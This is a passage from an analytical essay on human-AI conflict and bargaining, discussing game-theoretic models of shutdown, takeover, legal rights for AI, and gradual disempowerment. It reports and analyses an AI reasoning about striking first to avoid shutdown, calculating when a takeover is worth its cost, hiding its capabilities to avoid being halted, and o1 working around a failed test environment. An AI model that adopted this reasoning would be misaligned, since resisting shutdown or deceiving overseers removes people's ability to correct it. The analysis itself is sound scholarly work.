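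Humans might build a hidden device that could erase every copy of an AI system, intending to use it only in an emergency. If the AI learned of the device, it could not tell whether the device was meant for emergencies or for an attack. Its estimate of the risk might then rise enough to make striking first the better option.

Totschnig's argument also requires an AI that has something to lose from shutdown, unlike one whose only goal is to finish today's task. Some systems have resisted shutdown in experiments.

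### Salib and Goldstein's attack-or-ignore game

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AI systems of roughly human-level ability can each attack or ignore the other.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

A human attack on an AI, broadly defined, includes shutting it down, retraining it to have other goals, or controlling it so tightly that it cannot pursue its own. AI companies have a commercial reason to do these things, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The law treats the system as property and supports the owner's decision. The company benefits from the shutdown, while other people bear most of the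 risk that the AI will fight back.

The AI would rather use the world's resources for its own goals than leave them to humans. Each side also has a reason to make its attack decisive, since an opponent that survives could recover and strike back.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they could have used an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. They prefer the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many situations without effective law, and because it is the hardest kind of problem to resolve. That difficulty makes it a good test for a remedy, but is not evidence that humans and AI systems will be in one. An AI company may well gain by replacing an imperfect system, even a peaceful one. It is less clear that humanity as a whole would gain, particularly if the system would fight back.

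They reject two simpler remedies. Threatening to punish AI systems for violence would not deter them, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A legal right not to be deleted would help only in some versions of the game. For an exploited AI to prefer obeying, it must get more than the 1000 it would get by fighting. For humans to prefer exploiting it, they must keep more than the 3000 they would get by leaving it alone. Both are possible if there is 5000 to divide, but not if there is only 3999. The AI would also suspect that humans would later withdraw a right that reduced their payoff so much.

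### Contract, property and tort rights

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims (lawsuits for compensation for wrongful harm). They have ordinary trade in mind. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce that deal. They do not expect humans and AI systems to sign a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it.

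In their model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking a peaceful opponent. Peaceful trade is then the best outcome for both.

They recognize that rights would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Mutual attack would still be an equilibrium, so fear could start a war. But they argue that large gains from trade would make cooperation the rational choice, and that granting the rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

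How secure peace is depends on how much the two sides gain from trade. When trade is worth 5,001 in total, each side does better to attack if it sees even a 0.1% chance that the other will. That threshold rises to 50% when trade is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds, and to about 83% at 10,000. So rights might make peace possible, but not at all secure unless both sides expect to trade for a long time.

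They leave out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. With their numbers, this is often wrong. If each side values a trade in the next round at 99% of a trade now, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300, less than the 5000 from attacking. Endless trade is worth more than 5000 only if each side values the next trade at more than 99.94% of the present one. Bigger gains from each trade would lower that threshold.

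Evidence that trade can promote peace includes a randomized trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace, as well as studies of trade between countries and religious groups. All of it comes from humans, who cannot copy themselves or do without each other's labour.

The proposal also requires that humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI could be better than people at every task and still hire them, if doing so freed something scarce for more valuable work. An AI short of computer chips could pay humans to maintain its servers and use the chips for its own projects. But if it is short of energy, which humans also need to live, it might do better to let them starve and take their power stations.

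Another objection is that AI systems could use their earnings to become so powerful that they no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. They also argue that war is practically assured without rights, so granting them would at worst delay it, though they concede that the delayed war could be more destructive. This reply assumes that humans and AI systems start in a prisoner's dilemma. If they start in an assurance game instead, peace is possible without new rights, and rights that made AI systems much stronger could endanger that peace.

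To reassure people who worry that granting AI rights would be irreversible, they suggest that humans would unite to override those rights if AI systems did something very frightening. But a peaceful AI would then have to worry that it could lose everything because of another system's crime or a false alarm.

### How much an AI would pay to escape shutdown

Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (January 2026) calculates how large the penalty for a takeover could be before an AI would prefer to accept the risk of shutdown. The AI earns a reward of 1 for each step it runs. If it cooperates, there is a fixed chance at each step that people will shut it down permanently. If it takes over, it incurs a one-time penalty, misses one step's reward, and then runs forever with no risk of shutdown.

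Suppose the AI's discount factor is 0.99 and there is a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. Cooperating is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.3 steps of reward. Taking over is worth 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99 steps, minus the reward lost in the takeover. The AI therefore gains by taking over if it loses less than about 48.7 steps of reward in doing so. For a less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, the limit is only about 3.7 steps.

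Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which may make it look much more attractive than it is. If a failed attempt leads to shutdown, the AI in the first example needs about a 51% chance of success to justify an attempt, even if trying has no other downside. The table gives results for other shutdown risks, with the discount factor still at 0.99.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Highest cost worth paying, if success is certain | Lowest chance of success worth trying for, if the attempt is free |
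|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 | 51% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 82.2 | 17% |

Fear could escalate from here. Saklakov treats the risk of shutdown as fixed but notes that an AI that expects an attack has more reason to strike. If people grow suspicious and raise the risk of shutdown from 1% to 5%, a strike with a 20% chance of success becomes worth attempting. The AI would need a much better chance of success if people could credibly promise to shut it down less often.

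Saklakov concludes that alignment is crucial, but he models an aligned AI as one that loses so much by harming people or seizing power that takeover is never worthwhile. The theorem that aligned AI never confronts humans is therefore true by definition. An AI that doesn't care about people can also stay peaceful in this model. In one of his examples, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk does not take over, because it would lose 50 steps of reward by doing so.

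### The same values with different beliefs

Beliefs other than fear can also cause a fight. Suppose a health official and an AI system both want as few people as possible to die in an epidemic, and neither cares who gets the credit. Under the old treatment plan, 500 people will die. A new plan will prevent every death if it works, but 1,000 people will die if it fails. The official thinks it has a 0.7 chance of working, and the AI thinks it has a 0.3 chance.

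| | Deaths the official expects | Deaths the AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| **New plan** | 300 | 700 |
| **Old plan** | 500 | 500 |
| **Struggle for control, with even odds** | 400, plus any deaths in the struggle | 600, plus any deaths in the struggle |

The official and the AI would each overrule the other to save lives. Each would rather start a struggle that killed up to 100 people than let the other decide. Making the AI care more about human life would not help, and might make it more determined to overrule her.

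They still have better options than fighting. They could toss a coin, as long as the loser would accept the result, or try the new plan in one town first. Both want to know whether the plan works, so they share an interest in the trial that rivals for a prize might not have.

The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that some disagreements of this kind cannot last. If two agents start with the same prior probabilities, update them correctly on what they learn, and have common knowledge of their current estimates, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The agents do not have to share their evidence.

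For example, suppose the official and the AI both started at 0.5, and then each saw one independent piece of evidence. Hers favoured the new plan by 7 to 3, and the AI's counted against it by 7 to 3. If both know this is how they reached their estimates, she can infer the AI's evidence from its estimate of 0.3, and it can infer hers from her 0.7. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so both return to 0.5. They now expect 500 deaths from the new plan, the same as from the old one, and no longer have a reason to fight.

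Humans and AI systems may not meet the theorem's conditions. A person's starting assumptions come from her life and education, while an AI's come from its training, so the two may differ. People also often update their beliefs incorrectly. And the official has to believe that 0.3 is the AI's real estimate. If she suspects that the AI secretly wants the new plan to fail, she may ignore what it tells her. The AI may then be tempted to claim 0.1 to get her attention, which would give her a good reason to distrust it. Identical values therefore help much less if each side doubts that the other has them.

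### The same payoffs and the wrong moves

Agents can also fail together when they agree on the goal and the facts. This happened on the night of 1 July 2002, when a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course above Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the passenger crew to descend. Seconds later, the jet's automatic collision-avoidance system signalled them to climb, while the cargo plane's system signalled its crew to descend. The passenger crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their collision-avoidance system, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

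Everyone involved had the same interest, since they would all live if one plane climbed and the other descended. But they lacked a clear rule about which instruction took priority. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

A failure of this kind can also create fear. Suppose an operator and an AI system both try to stop a chemical leak, and each reverses the other's commands. Someone who reads the records later may conclude that the AI was fighting its operator. If that raises people's estimate of the chance that the AI is hostile from 2% to 10%, the estimate passes the 8% threshold in the assurance game, even though the AI wanted the same thing they did.

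### Is fear of shutdown itself a clash of values?

A critic could say that the fear cases still depend on conflicting values, since an AI fears shutdown only because it wants something that shutdown would prevent, and humans want to be able to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein likewise treat conflicting goals as the first necessary condition for a threat from AI.

The critic is right that fear of attack needs some opposition of interests. In the assurance game, each side would rather be the lone attacker than the victim. If both sides had the same payoff in every outcome, as the two aircraft did, neither could expect the other to attack for its own advantage. But the opposition need not come from conflicting final values, as with Francis I and Charles V. If two agents both want to survive and either can destroy the other, their interests are opposed to this extent.

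Both sides in an assurance game rank peace first, so their differences are not enough to make them fight. If each could see what the other wanted, and knew that the other could see it too, they would have no reason to attack. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would still have a reason to attack even if they knew all this.

This reply works only if peace really is the best outcome for both sides. It might be, if people would happily leave the AI running once they trusted it. But software companies routinely replace old products with better ones, even when the old ones have done no harm. If a company plans to replace the AI, and the AI's goals require it to keep running, the company would most like the AI to give way. Better information would then confirm the AI's fear, and the two sides would have to bargain over whether to shut the AI down.

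## When one side is far stronger

The bargaining model is less informative when one side has little to fear from a fight. Goldstein writes that strategic models of conflict "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills".

Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war against humanity and would lose only 0.5% of what is at stake by fighting. It will reject any settlement that gives it less than 98.5%, so humans can get at most 1.5%. The model still predicts peace, because humans would rather settle than fight. But the share the weaker side keeps in a settlement then matters more than whether the two sides fight.

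The stronger side may not need to make threats, because it can outbid the weaker one. Suppose a farmer rents a field for $1,000 a year, and a company that runs AI systems offers the landlord $10,000 to put a data centre there. The landlord accepts, the farmer leaves, and food becomes slightly more expensive. If this happens to most fields and power stations, landowners will get rich, but people who own nothing may be unable to afford food or heating. The economics writer Noah Smith gives a milder, current example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Agricultural businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short.

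### Better than no deal, worse than before

A party to a negotiation will accept anything better than its disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, compares the disagreement point with what the party would have had if the two sides had never met, which for humans is life before AI.

The two benchmarks can differ widely. A village might draw its water from a river until a company starts pumping most of it out upstream. The company then offers the villagers a small payment for the rest. Refusing would not bring back the water they have already lost, so they accept. Both sides are better off than they would be without the deal, but the villagers are poorer than they were before the company came.

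Mohseni uses this distinction to test the common hope that humans and AI will remain partners because each will need the other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. He asks whether a mutualism could last if the AI did not care about humans at all, and if not, how much it would have to care.

### What keeps an uncaring AI generous

In his model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans receive a share *x*, and their welfare is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their welfare is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.632. New technology from the AI raises *s*. If *s* reaches 10, humans can match that welfare with a tenth of the resources. The model's other quantities describe the AI and what happens if talks fail.

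| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability, κ | What the AI achieves towards its own goal with all the resources and full human help |
| Independence, θ | The fraction of this that it could achieve without human help |
| Cost to the AI, γ | The fraction of κ that humans could make it lose if talks failed |
| Cost to humans, δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans would lose if talks failed |
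| Alignment, α | The weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1, with the rest on its own goal |
| Bargaining power, *p* | The AI's advantage in splitting whatever the two sides gain by agreeing |

Suppose first that α is 0. The AI then gives humans resources only to pay for their help or to avoid the harm they could do. It can get θκ by keeping everything and working alone, or (1 − *x*)κ by giving humans a share *x* and keeping their help. The second option is better as long as *x* is less than 1 − θ. If humans can also make a breakdown cost the AI γκ, the limit rises to 1 − θ + γ. So humans can end up better off than they were before AI only if

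share they need < (1 − θ) + γ

The right-hand side is human leverage, which combines the AI's dependence on people with the damage they could do to it.

Suppose humans need a share of 0.1. If the AI could produce 80% of its output alone, their leverage is 0.2, and a deal can give them that share. If it could produce 95% alone, their leverage is only 0.05, and they can't get what they need however well they negotiate. If they could also destroy 8% of the AI's output, their leverage would rise to 0.13, which is enough.

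In this model, greater capability increases what the AI can do alone and with help in the same proportion, so it does not by itself reduce the AI's dependence. But it does weaken humans' threats. If humans can destroy 8 units of output, an AI with a capability of 100 would lose 8% of its total, while one with a capability of 1,000 would lose 0.8%. At 95% independence, humans' leverage against the second AI would be 0.058, which is less than they need.

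Mohseni assumes that an AI will become more independent of humans as it becomes more capable, and that humans' ability to harm its interests will not keep pace. He does not derive either trend. If new tasks for people kept appearing, the AI might never stop depending on humans.

Leverage makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. Suppose an AI can do nothing without human workers but has nearly all the bargaining power. The workers need 5% of the resources to keep working, and without a deal their welfare would fall to half its pre-AI level. If the AI offers them exactly 5%, their welfare with *s* at 10 is about 0.39, which is above the 0.32 they would have without a deal but well below the 0.63 they had before.

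Competition between AIs for human partners would raise the offer, though never above 1 − θ, because an AI that offered more would do better alone. Competition between people lowers the offer. If an AI can get the same help from any of several groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. Control over computer chips, for example, gives leverage to whoever holds it, which may not be humanity as a whole. Mohseni computes a case in which 5% of the population control what the AI depends on. They need no goodwill from the AI until its independence passes 92%, while everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is only 50%. The needs differ because he assumes that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose.

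### How much the AI would have to care

If the AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, they can stay above their old level of welfare only if the AI cares about them. Giving them the share *x* they need costs the AI κ*x* in progress towards its own goal, and secures human welfare of *b* = 0.632. The AI gains by its own standards only if α*b* is greater than (1 − α)κ*x*, which means that

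α > κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*)

This lower bound applies however the two sides bargain. An AI that can dictate terms must care a little more than this, because it stops giving once it values keeping the next unit of resources more than giving it away. The table gives both figures for two cases. In the first, humans always need a tenth of the resources. In the second, the share they need shrinks as fast as capability grows, so that *x* = 1/κ.

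| Capability κ | Lower bound, *x* = 0.1 | If the AI dictates terms, *x* = 0.1 | Lower bound, *x* = 1/κ | If the AI dictates terms, *x* = 1/κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

If humans always need a tenth, the required alignment rises towards 1 as the AI becomes more capable. If their needs instead shrink in inverse proportion to the AI's capability, κ*x* stays at 1 and so the required alignment doesn't change.

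The required alignment depends on the units in which we measure the AI's output, so 0.94 does not mean "94% good". If the units were ten times as large, a capability of 100 would become 10, and the same AI would need an alignment of only 0.61. Mohseni therefore draws conclusions only about whether the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows, which does not depend on the units.

The alarming result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. A goal is insatiable if more resources always advance it, but the premise requires more than this. The value of an extra unit of resources to the AI must also grow without limit relative to its value to humans at the point where they regain their old welfare. The premise could be false if people's needs shrink quickly enough or if the AI's appetite for resources levels off. Mohseni doubts that needs can keep shrinking, since people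 will always require some land, food and energy.

The alignment an AI needs depends heavily on how its gains from extra resources level off. If its output rises with the square root of its resources, so that each extra unit helps less than the last, an AI with a capability of 100 that dictates terms still needs an alignment of about 0.93 instead of 0.96. But if it gains nothing from having more than half the resources, any alignment above zero is enough, because it loses nothing by giving humans the other half.

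Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. About 42% of the combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when that value did not grow. In both versions, about 37% required no alignment because human leverage was enough. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and do not measure how likely each outcome is.

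### Whether the care would last

AI developers copy, modify and retire their systems, so an AI population that cares about humans may not keep caring about them. Suppose caring AIs leave a tenth of their resources to humans, uncaring ones keep everything, and each kind spreads in proportion to what it keeps. The uncaring ones will then take over unless sanctions, such as fines or replacement by the developer, take at least a tenth of their resources on average. If a sanction takes half of an uncaring AI's resources, monitors must catch more than 20% of the uncaring AIs for the caring ones to spread faster.

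Suppose the monitors are AIs, caring ones catch 40% of offenders, and uncaring ones catch nobody. The system works as long as fewer than half of the AIs are uncaring. Beyond that point, too few monitors do their job, and the uncaring AIs spread until no others are left. This weakens the hope of Cappelen and colleagues that a world of many superintelligent AIs, only some of them aligned, might leave people a good share of resources. AIs that gave resources away would grow more slowly than those that kept them.

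Humans could also stop the transition to independent AI while they still had leverage. This raises the commitment problem again, since humans who expect a bad deal later may stop a transition that could benefit both sides. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans made this wasteful choice in 65% of the possible later situations if the AI did not care about them, and in 86% if its alignment was 0.8. The moderately caring AI gave them a better deal today, so they had more to protect. The wasteful halts disappeared only once the AI's alignment passed about 0.995.

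A policy of halting any AI known to be highly capable would give such AIs a reason to hide their abilities. Mohseni shows that if they lose little by hiding and are not too common, all of them will hide, including any that care about people but also want to keep running. The deception would therefore not be evidence for or against hostility, though someone who discovered it might take it as proof of hostility.

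### Comparative advantage

Some economists expect people to remain useful, and so to keep some leverage, even if AI becomes better than them at everything. In Smith's example, an hour of medical appointments is worth $1,000 if an AI does the work and $200 if a human doctor does, but the same computing power could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering. The AI should therefore work as an engineer and the human should see the patients, even though the AI is the better doctor. People have a comparative advantage in work where the alternative use of their time is worth least.

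Smith argues that more computing power would not end this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. As long as the amount of AI is limited, somebody has to choose where to use it.

The argument works only if AI faces a limit that people don't. Computing power is such a limit because human brains don't use any, but energy isn't, because people and data centres both need it. Suppose the energy and land that keep the doctor alive for an hour would produce $300 of value in a data centre. Employing her is still the best use of her time, but whoever owns the energy and land gains by taking them away from her. Smith acknowledges this danger, but he thinks governments would probably prevent it. He also thinks chip factories may remain the bottleneck, since their cost has tended to double every four years. When he republished the essay two years later, he presented it as a case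 for limiting the land and energy that data centres can use.

Comparative advantage also doesn't settle how well people would live. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that even if it holds, wages could collapse and few jobs could remain. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows that θ is below 1, so human help is worth something. For people to be better off than before, that help must be worth more than the share they need, and they must be able to charge for it.

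### What happened to the horses

The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but according to Smith, they needed urban land for stables and a great deal of human time, both of which became more valuable in other uses. Feed was not the problem, since calories became cheaper over the same period.

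A useful population can shrink drastically without anybody wishing it harm, as happened with horses. The farmers who bought tractors had nothing against horses, and many people liked them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that we still keep some, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

But people are in a better position than horses were, because they can own property, strike and vote for limits on the technology that might replace them. At present they also own the AI systems. Horse owners decided how many horses to breed, so the population could fall within a generation if they lost interest, and no AI has that power over humans. Farmers and city dwellers, who wanted the land for themselves, replaced horses with machines that had no goals. The closest parallel is a world in which some people use AI to replace others, which could happen even if no AI had any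 goals.

Some unequal partnerships in biology have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside our cells, descend from independent bacteria and have survived for well over a billion years. Mohseni answers that the stronger partner in such cases either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Domesticated animals survive on terms people set, which is not the kind of partnership most of us hope to have with AI.

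### Shared law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) suggests thinking about powerful AI as we would about a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and doesn't much care what the locals value. She wants low prices and confidence that nobody will rob or kill her. If robots far more capable than people respected human property under the same law that kept peace among the robots, people could live comfortably on what they owned, whatever the robots wanted.

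This answers part of the worry about outbidding. If people own the fields and power stations, AI systems that want them have to pay, and the owners get richer. But it helps only people who own something, and only if their income keeps up with prices. Somebody whose income rises tenfold while food becomes twenty times as expensive can buy half as much food.

Making the law last is the harder problem. AIs might respect human property because they want their own to be safe, and fear that robbing one group would put every other owner at risk. But they could also agree on a rule that protected only AIs. Human legal systems have often protected citizens' property while letting citizens take outsiders' land. Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, something else has to enforce the law for them. Enforcement could come from another AI, whose care for humans would then matter, or from a constraint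 built into each AI, which would itself be a kind of alignment.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights has the same problem. It relies on trade to keep the peace, and trade stops doing so once people have nothing that an AI needs. The proposal can therefore help only while AI still depends on people.

### The low cost of leaving people alone

Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) also favours legal rights, but in the discussion below the essay he gives a reason to expect peace even after people stop being useful. As human influence declines, he argues, harming people becomes easier but less worthwhile, because they are no longer in the way. Hardly anyone has a motive to attack hunter-gatherers today because they rarely obstruct anybody's plans, but many people would have one if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments.

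Barnett recognizes that wild animals are a less comforting comparison, since people who clear a forest kill the animals in it rather than give something up to protect them. He gives three reasons AIs might treat humans better. People can negotiate and make agreements. AIs may want a norm that protects the less capable, since newer models could one day outclass each of them. And people might use technology to make themselves more capable.

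The first gives people a way to ask for something but gives no one a reason to grant it. The second is more promising, but an AI could support a norm that protected only outdated AIs. The hunter-gatherer comparison also leaves out earlier history. Hunter-gatherers are few today partly because farmers and settlers targeted them for their land and took most of it.

Steven Byrnes, one of Barnett's critics in that discussion, points out that "negotiation" could also describe extortion. In his most extreme example, AIs offer people a painless death if they do not resist and a painful one if they do. Accepting is better for both sides than fighting, so the offer would count as a mutually beneficial deal in the bargaining model. Barnett doubts that extortion would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth, though he says he has not fully defended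 this view. Given Mohseni's distinction, he would still have to show that people would receive enough of that wealth to avoid a loss. If the economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the human part of it falls from 100 to 60, people are worse off despite the large overall gain.

Mohseni agrees with Barnett about one important case. If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything that people have, they lose nothing when talks fail and can carry on as before. He also accepts that people who care only about consumption would need little from the AI, so an AI with a limited goal would have little reason to harm them. But many people also want to be able to correct the AI, which requires it to give up more. He shows that the AI then has to care about people to some degree even if its goal is limited, and has to care more if human correction works well. The amount of care required does not rise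 with the AI's capability.

### Why we don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would bargain with us often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies that we don't trade with them because we can't talk to them. Ants could clean pipes, guard crops, find leaks inside walls and repair small cracks, and we couldn't force them to do most of this work. She estimates that a million ants would cost about $5 a day in sugar, and that they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria more cheaply than a human cleaner. Both sides would also benefit from an agreement that the ants leave our houses and we don't kill them, if we could explain it to them.

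AI systems can talk to us, so the communication barrier that keeps us from trading with ants does not apply to them. Grace's example also shows how easily we assume that a weaker party is useless. An ant is powerless against a human but can reach places no human can.

She concedes that we may eventually have less to offer AI than ants have to offer us. Ants can do many things that we can't, whereas AI may become able to do everything that we can. People would then have little to offer except their willingness to get out of the way, which has limited value. Suppose an exterminator charges $10 to clear a nest from a kitchen. The householder would pay the ants up to $10 worth of honey to leave, and both sides would be better off than with extermination. But the ants would still lose their nest, so they might well be worse off than if the house had never been built.

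### A little sunlight

Some optimists argue that a superintelligence would have no reason to bother with the Earth because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction of its energy to leave a gap for us. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't do it without a reason.

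Offering the superintelligence something in return for sunlight would work only if it could not get the same thing elsewhere with fewer resources. Yudkowsky doubts that people could use $77 worth of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than it could produce itself.

This refutes the argument he is attacking, because having little to lose by doing something is not a reason to do it. It also agrees with Mohseni's result that an uncaring, fully independent AI loses something on every unit it leaves to people. But how little the AI would lose matters a great deal if it cares about people even slightly. Suppose an AI values everything it could do with all the Sun's light at 100, on a scale where it values people's old welfare at 0.632. Under Mohseni's bound, the AI then needs to put a weight of only about 7 parts in 100 million on human welfare. For the required weight to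 reach 0.94, the AI would have to value the Sun's light at about 22 billion on the same scale.

Yudkowsky accepts that a very small amount of care would be enough. But he argues in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* that it would be as hard to create as complete care, just as writing a system that runs Windows 11 only occasionally is as hard as writing Windows 11. The comparison would fit if developers had to specify human welfare exactly before an AI could care about it at all. If training on human writing instead gives AI systems a rough concern for people, perhaps too weak or slightly misdirected, a little care is easier to produce than perfect care. That care might still not be enough if the AI cared only about a crude stand-in for human welfare, such as the number of people who report being happy.

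He also needs to show that a superintelligence would want all the sunlight. He argues that companies have no use for an easygoing AI, and that training systems on ever harder problems makes them more tenacious. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. His main example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a security test, the computer o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found another way to launch it and read the secret file it was looking for.

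This is good evidence of persistence, but not of insatiability. Reading the file completed o1's task, and a bigger computer would not have improved the result. Yudkowsky also suggests that an AI with many strange goals would probably have at least one that it could always use more energy to pursue, and that a lazy AI might build a successor without its limits. Either could be true of a future system, but we can't tell from o1's behaviour whether it will be.

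### Indifference, opposed interests and care

An indifferent AI can cause serious harm if it wants something that people depend on. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that plants and animals contain energy, so an AI indifferent to them could use them as fuel to finish its other work sooner. It could do this without regarding anyone as an enemy or having any view about people at all.

But indifference is harmless without scarcity, as with the mathematician AI that needs only a desktop computer. One side displaces the other only when they compete for a particular resource and the weaker side lacks the leverage to protect its share. This doesn't require opposed final values, where one side wants the other to do badly. The stronger side's values don't have to be strange either, since an AI that wanted to be rich, as many people do, could outbid people for land as effectively as one that wanted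 only theorems.

An AI can displace people even if it gives some weight to their welfare. In the table above, an AI with a capability of 10 must have an alignment above 0.61 for people to get the tenth of the resources they need. An AI with an alignment of 0.5 would give their welfare as much weight as its own goal, but would still leave them worse off than before it existed.

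## How humanity could lose without a conflict

Humanity might lose its power, or even die out, when no AI is competing with it. This differs from a stronger party outbidding people for land or energy, because that party still wants something they need. Relatively little academic literature covers cases without competition. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many present humans and machines as rivals, while few discuss politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. They searched in September 2024, so they missed some of the main work on slower routes to catastrophe.

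### What people could lose

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. He mentions two other routes to disempowerment. Some people might use AI to seize power from everyone else, or AI might make the world so complex that people could no longer understand or shape it. Showing that AI systems will never try to seize power would not rule out either route.

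Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. People suffer domination if AI systems have illegitimate power over them, incapacitation if they can no longer build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement if humans no longer influence the course of civilisation. One can happen without the others. If AI systems left the Earth to people and settled the rest of the galaxy, people might live well and govern themselves but would have no say in most of what civilisation did. Bales calls this disenfranchisement, though he accepts that some readers will not see it as a real loss of power.

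Bales argues that AI can gain power without people losing it, because power over others is different from the power to do things. When one party gains power over another, the other loses. But more than one party can gain the power to do things. For example, a researcher who cures cancer can do more with her new wealth, and her patients can do more with their better health. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the power to do things. To show that humans would be disempowered, it needs a further premise, such as that the systems will get resources by taking them from people.

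An AI would also have little reason to control people unless its abilities fell within a certain range. If it were too weak, it could not control them, and if it were strong enough, it would not need their labour or fear their resistance. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment through takeover depends on strong and speculative assumptions. The slower routes to disempowerment depend on different assumptions.

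### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence through a long series of ordinary decisions, even if no AI ever schemes for power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to fail if they neglect people too badly. We easily overlook this dependence because every society so far has had it.

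As AI takes over more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. AI systems may also be better than people at exploiting incentives that already reward harm. Trouble in one part of society then spreads to others, as when rich companies lobby for laws that make them richer. Eventually, people may be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to wages for over a century. People mostly produce things for other people, and they have money to spend because others need their work. If AI systems make better and faster decisions, a company that insists on human managers will lose business to one that lets AI manage. Expecting AI to take over a trade speeds this up, because students stop learning the trade and employers stop teaching it, so soon fewer people can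 do the work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may grow richer while most economic activity comes to serve the operations of AI systems. Good growth figures may hide this change. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford necessities.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 60 of it from taxes on wages. Citizens demand hospitals that would cost 10, and they can halve the revenue from wage taxes by striking. Refusing would cost the government 30, so it builds the hospitals. Now suppose AI companies pay most of the taxes and wage taxes bring in only 10. Refusing would then cost 5, so the government does better to refuse, even though it cares about its citizens as much as before.

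The best real-world evidence for this mechanism comes from states that live on oil revenue. They need less from their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this makes them more independent of the public. But even these states need guards and civil servants, so they show only part of what might happen with AI. Elections could still force a government to build the hospitals, but voters would find it harder to choose well if AI systems drafted laws that neither they nor their politicians understood.

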